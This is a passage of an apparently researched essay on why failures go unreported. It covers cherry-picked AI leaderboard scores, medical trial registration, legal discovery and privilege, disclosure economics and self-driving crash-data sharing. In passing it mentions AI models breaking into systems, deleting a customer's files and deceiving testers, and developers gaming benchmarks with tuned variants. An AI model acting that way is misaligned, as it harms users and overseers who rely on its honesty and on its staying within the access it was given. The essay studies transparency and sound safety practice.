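| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points | 22 points |

The first few variants inflate the best score the most, and more votes reduce the inflation by making each score less noisy. Publishing only the best result distorts failure rates in the same way. If a system's true failure rate is 10%, and its developer tests it on ten separate batches of 100 tasks and publishes only the best batch, the published failure rate will average about 5.7%.

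Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped. They did, but that doesn't refute the criticism. Margins of about 21 points either way imply a standard deviation of about 11, so two identical entries would differ by 12 points on average. The 17-point gap was ordinary noise, which benefits a company that can choose which score to publish.

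The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports two incompatible results for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which matches the table for σ = 5. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the larger estimates mix random error with real differences between variants.

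Suppose a company tests ten variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the random error in each measured score has a standard deviation (σ) of 10. The best-scoring variant would appear about 34 points above the average one. Some 27 or 28 of those points would be real, and only about 7 would disappear when new users vote. LMArena argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, and in this example most of the gain is a real improvement in what voters prefer.

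A model can please voters on one website without being a better model, though. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a statement from the leaderboard saying Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison also complained that the leaderboard's first reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* ignored the unpublished scores, which would help outsiders judge how well companies build models. The public leaderboard would show the same result for a company that released one good model after 26 poor attempts as for one that succeeded the first time.

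LMArena denied favouring large companies. It pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it also promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, goes further. Any model that a company tested anonymously before release now has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive, however many variants the company tested. This corrects most of the random inflation in scores. The site also keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. But companies may still test multiple variants and withdraw them, and the site shares their results only with the company that made them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena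 to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

### How medicine found its missing trials

Medicine has better evidence on publication bias because drug companies must send their trials to a regulator before they can sell a drug. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched medical journals for the same trials.

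| The regulator's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The regulator judged 51% of the trials positive, but to a doctor reading the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) would have appeared positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the regulator's data did. Most of the disappointing trials went unpublished. Another 11 were published as successes, which did additional damage, just as labelling failed robot episodes as successes does. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

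Trial registration creates a public list of trials before anyone knows the results. The organisers describe the treatment, the number of patients, the main outcome they will measure and when they will measure it. Readers can then see if a trial's results never appear, or if the published paper reports a different main outcome. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials whose organisers didn't register them at the start. A 2007 US law also requires the organisers of many trials to post results on the government's registry, normally within a year of finishing the main measurements.

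Compliance with the legal requirement to report clinical trial results has been patchy. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The regulator could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not done so. Even so, researchers could calculate these percentages only because the registry exists, and nobody could do the same for AI evaluations.

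Registration may also have changed what trials find. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease treatment trials funded by a US government institute. Registration became standard for these trials in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 published trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Treatments and standards of care also changed over this period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but researchers who register a trial have a harder time searching through many outcomes for a favourable one.

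### What registering AI evaluations would take

An AI developer could register an evaluation by recording, before running it, the exact version of the model, the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and instructions the model will have, and what counts as failure. The developer would also have to state when testing will stop, because otherwise it could keep testing until the results look good. Someone other than the developer should keep the record and the date it was made.

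A developer could keep its test questions secret and still commit to them in advance by depositing a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered the questions. Revealing the questions later would keep the next model from learning the answers in training, and the hash would expose any questions swapped after the developer saw the results.

The volume of tests is a harder problem. A clinical trial is expensive and has an obvious beginning, while a developer may automatically test hundreds of intermediate versions of a model. Registering each test by hand would be pointless. It would make more sense to register the tests that a developer intends to cite in a system card or use in a release decision, and to publish an automatic count of all other runs of those tests. Readers could then at least discount a published score that was the best of 40 runs.

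Developers would also need a reason to comply. Medical journals could insist on registration because researchers wanted to publish in them, and the US regulator had the full antidepressant results because companies needed its approval. AI companies, by contrast, can announce results on their own websites. Leaderboards have some leverage because companies want to appear on them. Arena, for example, could refuse to rank a model until its developer allowed every variant's scores to be published. A government that required safety tests before release could demand a registration number with the results.

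For academics, a gentler option is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results are known. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. That gap is probably too large to be explained by researchers choosing the format for riskier ideas, though some may do so. Registered reports would suit AI safety questions where a negative answer is useful, such as whether a proposed monitor catches misbehaviour that it wasn't trained on.

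Registration would do much less to reveal failures that nobody was looking for. A researcher who unexpectedly finds a model deleting files can't have registered the discovery in advance, but should still publish it, labelled as exploratory. A registry of planned tests also doesn't cover failures that happen after release.

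## How a written record of a failure becomes legal evidence

When an AI system hurts someone after release, whatever its developer wrote about the failure can become evidence. In a US lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over documents before trial, in a stage called discovery. Under the federal rules, a party can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence, as long as it is proportionate to the case and not privileged. For an injury blamed on a chatbot, that could include incident reports, bug tickets, messages between engineers and unpublished test results.

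Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In 1947, the judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality that US lawyers still use. A company is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. A thorough failure report estimates how often a fault occurs, describes how bad the consequences could be and recommends a fix. It therefore gives the plaintiff all three quantities in the company's own words.

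A report's date can also show that a company knew about a defect before someone was injured. vLex's *§ 13.02 Rationale*, part of a treatise on evidence, points out that an earlier accident is admissible to prove that an owner had notice of a defect. A company that circulated a report about a defect in March will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an injury from it in June. A near-miss report can prove notice as well as an accident report can.

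Proof that a company knew of a danger costs it the most when it leads to punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. California, for example, allows them for conscious disregard of other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, down from the jury's $125 million, over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a rear-end collision. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that managers knew this and knew they could fix it cheaply.

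### What the report costs its author

Suppose a company notices a fault that has a 10% chance of seriously injuring a customer in the next year. If the customer sues and wins, the company pays $10 million in compensation and possibly another $40 million in punitive damages. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| | Chance of accident | Expected compensation per accident | Expected punitive damages per accident | Expected cost |
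|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 10% | 40% × $10m = $4m | 2% × $40m = $0.8m | $0.48m |
| Report, then a fix | 4% | 60% × $10m = $6m | 5% × $40m = $2m | $0.32m |
| Report, no fix | 10% | 70% × $10m = $7m | 30% × $40m = $12m | $1.9m |

Writing the report and acting on it is the cheapest option here. Writing it and then doing nothing costs about four times as much as never writing it. Even with a fix, the report raises the expected cost of any accident that still happens from $4.8 million to $8 million, so the company saves money only if the fix removes more than 40% of the risk. A lawyer who doubts that the engineers will get the budget for a fix has a reason to discourage the report.

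The table leaves out the price of the fix. It also leaves out what other developers could learn from the report, a benefit the company has little reason to count.

### Privilege and the Capital One report

Lawyers can shield some records from disclosure. As Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with consultants whom a lawyer hires to help. Work-product protection covers documents prepared because someone expects a lawsuit, though a court can lift it if the other side has a substantial need for the documents and no reasonable alternative. Neither protects the underlying facts, so plaintiffs who can't get the investigators' analysis can still ask for the server logs.

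Showing a document to any outsider may waive attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection usually survives unless the outsider is an adversary. A company that wants to keep its failure report privileged therefore has a strong reason not to show it to outside safety researchers.

A company can have its lawyers direct an investigation and still be ordered to give the report to the people suing it. After a 2019 breach exposed the data of about 100 million customers, the bank Capital One hired a law firm within days. The bank and the law firm then signed an agreement with the security company Mandiant, which would investigate as the lawyers directed and report to them. Customers sued and asked for the report, and in *In re Capital One* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over.

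The court accepted that a lawsuit was likely when Mandiant began its work. But Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the threat of a lawsuit, and it couldn't. Mandiant had been on contract since 2015, and the new agreement listed the same services as a contract from January 2019. The bank paid first from a retainer it had classed as "business critical" and then from its cybersecurity budget, and later relabelled those payments as legal expenses. It had also sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it needed the report for business reasons.

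So Capital One's preparations for a breach counted against it. The bank warned that companies would stop keeping investigators on contract or would hire unfamiliar ones. The judge replied that companies could still protect a report by using different vendors, teams or scopes of work. The public gained little because the plaintiffs received the report under a protective order, which limits what they can do with it.

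Other courts have protected incident reviews. In *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that attorney-client privilege covered documents from a county board that reviews critical incidents. It ordered the return or destruction of copies the county had already handed over, though one of the three judges dissented in part. An AI company that sets up an incident review can't be sure which of these rulings a court would follow.

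### Investigations that end without a report

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how lawyers respond to this uncertainty. Between 2020 and 2022, they held 69 interviews with people who handle cyberattacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They contacted all ten law firms that appeared on more than two insurers' lists of approved lawyers, then other specialists and people the interviewees recommended. At least two of the three researchers attended each interview, and one took notes instead of recording it, because recording made people uncomfortable. They sent participants a summary to correct, and coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

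None of the 23 lawyers always wanted a written report from the investigators, and about half normally told them not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. An investigator said lawyers wanted a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to list all the client's "screw ups".

Some lawyers were less willing to commission a report when the company's security was poor or a lawsuit was likely. The reports that exist therefore make security failures look milder than they are.

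Lawyers also keep recommendations out of written reports. One lawyer worried that if a report recommended nine fixes and the client made only three, one of the other six might have prevented the next attack. Many lawyers thought it was enough to pass on advice by phone, but one investigator objected that he wasn't going to read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. *Privilege Under Pressure* (2025), which the law firm Greenberg Traurig published after these interviews, still advises companies to go over reports live with investigators and to limit who receives emails.

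Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are, or that the Capital One ruling caused them. They also recruited heavily from firms that get their work through insurers, and those firms were the keenest to avoid reports. The lawyers may be overestimating the danger, since most breaches never lead to a lawsuit and few of the lawsuits reach discovery.

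Security audits done before a breach get little legal protection, but most interviewees thought companies do them anyway because the benefit of preventing an attack outweighs the legal risk. Some lawyers did tone down alarming findings. If AI companies behave similarly, legal exposure threatens their incident write-ups more than their routine pre-release testing.

### Repairs and self-criticism

US evidence law gives a company's repairs after a failure more protection than its explanations of what went wrong. Under *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a product defect. Without the rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would look like an admission of fault. A judge can still admit evidence of the repair for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible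 if the company disputes that.

If a developer retrains a chatbot after it harms a user, that user probably can't cite the new version as proof that the old one was defective. But the user may be able to cite the report explaining the retraining, because courts generally don't count post-accident reviews as remedial measures, according to vLex's *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts notes in its guide to evidence, however, that courts there have also excluded the results of a defendant's investigation into an accident's causes.

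The rule fits AI products poorly because it covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. If a developer fixes a flaw in its website in March but leaves it in its phone app, someone harmed by the app in June can tell the jury about the March fix.

Courts also disagree about whether the improvement has to be connected to the injury. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) contrasts two cases. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance Co.*, an appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label and held that the manufacturer's motive for the change was irrelevant. In *In re Davol*, a trial judge required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. Developers update AI models constantly and for many reasons. Under the *Davol* approach, a developer might therefore have to show that an update responded to the injury, most obviously by producing the incident report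 it wanted to keep private.

Companies have also asked courts to recognise a "self-critical analysis" privilege for candid internal reviews. Under one version of the test, the public must have an interest in such reviews, disclosure must be likely to discourage them, and the company must have kept the document confidential. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* cites *Tice v. American Airlines*, in which the airline successfully withheld consultants' safety reports, though the plaintiffs were suing over forced retirement rather than a crash.

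The Ninth Circuit was less favorable to the privilege in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), in which an injured crew member sought the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The trial court had protected the minutes, but the Ninth Circuit held that even if the privilege exists, it doesn't cover voluntary routine safety reviews. An AI company would be unwise to rely on the privilege.

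### Trade secrets, public records and private conversations

Companies also withhold failure records because the records are valuable. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Knowledge of what doesn't work can qualify. For example, a list of training methods that made a model less reliable would save a rival from trying them. The company loses trade secret protection for the list if it publishes it, and it can sue an employee who leaks it.

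A record given to a regulator can stay private. The Freedom of Information Act allows US agencies to withhold confidential commercial information, and for decades many courts required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

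A company can meet the first half of this test by never publishing its failures. Tesla relied on the same category of protected business information when it claimed that its crash narratives were confidential. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a document, but courts have disagreed about what counts as harm to a business, a dispute that a law requiring publication would avoid.

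Privacy is a better objection to disclosure, because chat logs can contain medical details, confessions and the names of people who never used the chatbot. Under European law, companies need a legal basis to share personal data and must not keep it longer than necessary. These rules also give companies a respectable reason to delete evidence of failures.

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In November, she ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, despite OpenAI's privacy objections, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Safety researchers have no comparable power to compel disclosure, but the order shows that a court can find the privacy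 risk manageable on this scale, even though removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity.

### Investors as plaintiffs

Anthropic has filed to go public, which will give investors new grounds to sue over undisclosed failures. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares covered by a registration statement can sue if the statement misstated an important fact or omitted one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Courts decide whether an uncertain event is important enough by weighing its probability and likely size. A model's intrusion into a major customer's systems might qualify, but a near miss in a robotics laboratory almost certainly wouldn't.

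In 2018, Google discovered a bug that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Shareholders of its parent company, Alphabet, later sued. They alleged that an internal memo had warned that disclosure would attract regulators, while Alphabet told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court revived the lawsuit in 2021, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

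Securities law will probably lead companies to disclose that some serious failures happened, but few of the technical details. A company can satisfy investors with a paragraph about an incident and its financial consequences, which gives a researcher very little to study.

### Internal records in AI lawsuits

In chatbot-harm cases, plaintiffs can use the output of a company's own safety monitor as evidence against it. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for the model, GPT-4o, into a week. If the case reaches trial, the records behind that release decision will be important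 evidence.

If a company has no monitor, a plaintiff can't accuse it of ignoring the monitor's warnings, but could argue that it should have had one. Records can also help the defence. OpenAI, which denies responsibility, cited the chat history to argue that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

The internal records in many such cases will never become public. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle a Florida mother's lawsuit over her son's death, along with several similar cases. Settlements end discovery, and documents already exchanged under a protective order usually stay confidential.

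Public statements can become evidence too. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. If the case is not dismissed early, the plaintiffs will presumably ask for internal evidence behind those warnings. Company lawyers may respond by advising executives to say less about risk.

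### What concealment cost Cruise

Keeping quiet about a failure also has risks. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath and pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet.

According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Cruise employees briefed NHTSA the morning after the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging failed to play. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day, but its written report left out the dragging, and so did a second report ten days after the crash.

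Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, as Chapman (2024) reported in *NHTSA*, and California's utilities regulator fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November 2024, Cruise admitted the criminal charge and agreed to a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.

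These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors. Losing its California permit hurt Cruise far more. The state's motor vehicle department cited danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information as reasons for that decision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, though it blamed the cost and growing competition.

Cruise also eventually disclosed much more than one missing sentence. Prosecutors credited it for publishing the findings of its internal investigation and sharing privileged documents with the government.

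### Tesla's missing crash data

The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* was much larger. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

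The plaintiffs had long sought data that the car recorded around the crash, which Tesla had said it couldn't find. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's computer, and that the car had also sent it to Tesla's servers shortly after the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and "honestly hadn't thought it was there", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

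In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Michigan Public (2025) describes a dispute over a pre-trial agreement that capped punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla applies the cap to its own share, which would reduce what it owes from $243 million to $172 million. The plaintiffs apply it to the full $129 million, which would leave the award unchanged.

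Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Florida's attorney general asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

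Jurors don't explain punitive awards, and these jurors also heard evidence about Autopilot's design and marketing, so nobody can say how much of the $200 million was due to the missing data. But the dispute over the data can't have helped Tesla, and companies deciding whether to withhold crash data now have this verdict to consider.

### Whether liability suppresses records

The earlier cost example assumed that a company could keep its knowledge hidden by not writing a report. Suppose instead that there is a probability *q* that plaintiffs prove the company knew anyway, from logs, messages or former employees. Jurors who suspect a cover-up might raise the expected cost of an accident to $28 million. Without a report, the expected cost per accident is then

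(1 − *q*) × $4.8m + *q* × $28m

This is more than the $8 million cost with a report and a fix when *q* is above about 14%, even if the fix prevents no accidents. For a serious injury involving an AI system, *q* could easily be that high, because these systems produce detailed logs and the victim has a reason to look for them. A near miss usually has no victim and leads to no lawsuit, so *q* is close to zero.

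Openness can also reduce lawsuits. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Kachalia and colleagues studied the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had begun telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. The rate of new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no control group, and the hospitals disclosed errors to the people harmed rather than to the public. An AI company with millions of users might attract more claims by publicising a fault.

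Liability probably suppresses more of the records that safety researchers need than it produces. Lawsuits can reveal the facts of a few severe injuries, but often years later and only to the parties. Near misses seldom reach court. The threat of a lawsuit also discourages companies from writing down the causes of failures and their recommendations. The evidence for this suppression comes mainly from cybersecurity, and nobody has done a similar study inside AI companies.

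Weaker liability would also give companies less reason to prevent accidents and to be truthful about them. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest separating the facts of an incident from the analysis. A company's response to a breach would have its own privilege, which would still apply if the company shared the material with insurers, auditors and regulators, and a rule like Rule 407 would limit use of the response in court. In exchange, the company would have to preserve and disclose standard technical evidence. The payment-card industry already requires a certified investigator to examine breaches of card data and share the results with its standards council.

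For an AI incident, the disclosed evidence could include the transcript, the model version, the tools the model could use and any alerts from monitors. If internal analysis were protected from discovery, plaintiffs would lose some frank assessments, which are often their best proof that a company knew about a danger and did nothing. The protection should therefore cover only analysis written after an incident, and earlier warnings should remain open to discovery.

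## How reputation and competition reward silence

A company with no lawsuit to fear may still keep its failures private because of how customers and rivals would respond. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) independently argued that such secrecy shouldn't last, because buyers assume the worst of a silent seller, which gives every seller except the worst a reason to disclose. If they were right, disclosure laws would be redundant, as Hotz and Xiao (2006) point out in *Strategic Information Disclosure*.

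Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each seller knows its own quality and can prove it. For AI, quality could mean the safety of a company's system, and price could mean the revenue its reputation brings. If nobody discloses, buyers pay every seller the average, 0.5, so sellers above 0.5 earn more by proving their quality. The remaining silent sellers average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose too, which lowers the silent average to 0.125. This "unravelling" continues until every seller above 0 has disclosed. Researchers could then treat any AI company that published no failure data as the most dangerous in the field.

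### How a small cost or a little doubt protects silence

Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general condition for the seller who is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a disclosure cost of *c*, that seller's quality *T* satisfies

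*T* − *c* = *T*/2

The left side is what the seller keeps after paying to prove its quality. The right side is the average quality of all sellers below *T*, which is what buyers pay a silent seller. The solution is *T* = 2*c*, so at a cost of 0.2, the worst 40% of sellers stay silent. At a cost of 0.5, even the best seller has no reason to disclose.

For an AI company, the drawbacks of disclosure include engineers' time, legal risk, bad publicity and whatever its rivals learn. In the example, a company with a quality of 0.39 stays silent although it is nearly twice as good as the average silent company. Outsiders can't distinguish it from a company with a quality of 0.01.

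Ronald Dye removed the cost in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) and supposed instead that some sellers have no information to disclose and can't prove that they have none. Buyers then give silent sellers some benefit of the doubt, and informed sellers with bad news can hide among the uninformed. Let *p* be the chance that a seller is uninformed. The formula that Jiang (2025) gives in *Communication games between managers and market* becomes, for evenly spread quality,

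*p*(0.5 − *y*) = (1 − *p*) × *y*²/2

where *y* is the quality below which informed sellers stay silent. This simplifies to *y* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*). If sellers have the information half the time, *y* is about 0.41. Counting the uninformed, 71% of all sellers are then silent. A very small doubt is enough to have an effect. With a 1% chance that a seller is uninformed, the worst 9% of informed sellers can still hide.

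Such doubt is often reasonable in AI, because a company may not have run a particular test, or its monitors may have missed a failure. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by searching old transcripts, so a company that reports no incidents might not know of any. A public register of evaluations would make ignorance a less plausible excuse by showing which tests a company had run.

Together, the two problems keep more sellers silent than either does alone. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adapts the standard equation to include both. With a disclosure cost of 0.2 and a 50% chance that a seller is uninformed, informed sellers below about 0.63 stay silent.

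Companies sometimes volunteer really bad news, although these simple models predict that they never do. Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises in the earnings forecasts that companies chose to publish. They explain this by supposing that disclosure costs vary and that only the company knows its own cost. A company with a low cost will publish fairly bad news, while one with a high cost may withhold good news. Anthropic, for example, may lose relatively little by admitting a failure because it advertises its safety research.

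Bertomeu and colleagues also show that sellers may disclose even when disclosure is costly. If extremely bad outcomes are common enough, buyers suspect silent sellers of hiding one, so even mediocre sellers find it worth paying to show that they aren't. AI companies would face similar pressure if their customers thought silence might conceal a catastrophe.

### Audiences that trust silence too much

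Unravelling also requires buyers to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this with 324 people in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* In each round, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

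About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed their number, but most senders with a 2 hid it. Theory predicts that they should reveal a 2, because receivers should assume that a hidden number is a 1. In practice, receivers guessed too high, so hiding a 2 was more profitable than revealing it.

Receivers who never learned the hidden numbers were still guessing wrong after 45 rounds. Behaviour matched the theoretical prediction only in a version where players switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Late in the session, showing people overall statistics on how often senders disclosed each number did not fully correct their guesses. These results are a bad sign for AI, because customers seldom find out what a company has withheld. An annual ranking of companies by transparency would resemble the overall statistics more than the round-by-round feedback.

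A cautious company might also stay silent because it doesn't know how its audience will react. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers disclosure by a firm that is unsure what its audience prefers. An AI company's detailed account of a model deceiving its testers could impress safety researchers but alarm a bank that was about to buy the model.

Hotz and Xiao describe another reason for silence, one that affects even sellers of good products. If buyers learn that two competing products are equally good, they may choose on price, which lowers both sellers' profits. An AI company with an excellent safety record might therefore have little to gain from a comparison that showed its closest rival was just as safe.

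Industries have behaved as if disclosure would hurt them. Hotz and Xiao note that US trade associations opposed inspection and disclosure rules for used cars, hygiene grades on restaurant doors, and mandatory reporting of serious medical errors. They also cite a study which found that after Los Angeles County restaurants had to start posting hygiene grades in the late 1990s, customers became more responsive to hygiene and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. The grades should have made little difference if diners had already been drawing the right conclusions from restaurants' silence.

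### What employees of self-driving companies think

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Hauke Sandhaus, Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang, Wendy Ju and Qian Yang asked people in the self-driving industry why companies don't share records of crashes and near-crashes. They interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations in 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each, and sorted the answers into themes.

An interview study of autonomous-vehicle (AV) companies identified two main barriers to sharing crash data. The first is that the data reveals how a company designs its cars and is expensive to produce. This makes sharing it political "even within a company", according to the study, which Kelley (2025) quotes in *Why companies don't share AV crash data*. One interviewee described a data-labelling department of 600 to 700 people. A team that has spent its budget finding the few important minutes in months of driving may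 be reluctant to give them to another team, let alone to a competitor. The second barrier is that employees see safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage rather than a public good.

The interviewees saw some point in sharing. One complained that it was wasteful for so many companies' cars to record the same streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. They also did not think privacy was a serious obstacle, since companies already blur faces. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that privacy may partly be an excuse.

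Twelve interviews are enough to identify reasons for secrecy but not to estimate how common each one is. Even if the 12 people had been a random sample and had all agreed on a point, roughly a fifth of the industry's staff might still disagree. Sandhaus and colleagues instead recruited them through personal contacts, which probably favoured people who were willing to talk. All of them worked in research, engineering or technical management, and one was a university professor. A company's lawyers might have given more weight to privacy and liability. The interviews also reflect a Western point of view. Nobody has published a similar study of AI companies that build language models.

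### What a failure record tells a rival

The interviewees said a competitor could learn four things from safety data: how a company defines a dangerous event, how it builds its machine-learning systems, where its cars fail, and who might be legally responsible for a crash. The definitions alone can be valuable. One engineer's team had developed a search that a rival could copy in an afternoon. The team searched its recordings for a person lying on the ground, because that often meant a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist.

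A failure record also spares a rival the work of finding the failure. If a dangerous situation comes up once in every million miles, a company has to drive about three million miles for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A competitor with the recording can add the situation to its simulator without driving those miles. Recordings can also reveal future products, since some come from prototypes with unreleased sensors or software.

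For language models, the equivalent might be a transcript in which an agent deletes a customer's files. Rivals can learn from it which task to test, and their sales teams can learn which weakness to mention.

According to Smith's lecture, how disclosure affects competitors depends on whether the news applies to the whole market or to one company. A crash caused by a badly fitted sensor embarrasses the company responsible but teaches its rivals little, while one that exposes a weakness shared by every company's vision system could help all of them. Companies may therefore have the strongest competitive reason to withhold the records that would be most useful to safety research.

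Sandhaus and colleagues therefore propose separating the safety lesson from the trade secret. A company could describe an accident without releasing the raw video, or turn it into an "exam question" that every self-driving car must pass. Regulators could run a virtual city made up of these tests. Universities could act as intermediaries, an arrangement several interviewees preferred to sharing with competitors, and governments could help pay to prepare the data.

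The exam questions seem the most promising of these ideas for AI, because developers already test models in simulated tasks. A company could contribute the task its agent failed without revealing its training methods. However, Yang suggests that car companies would contribute tests because their own cars had probably already passed them. That gives companies a motive to take part, but the shared tests would leave out failures that nobody has solved yet.

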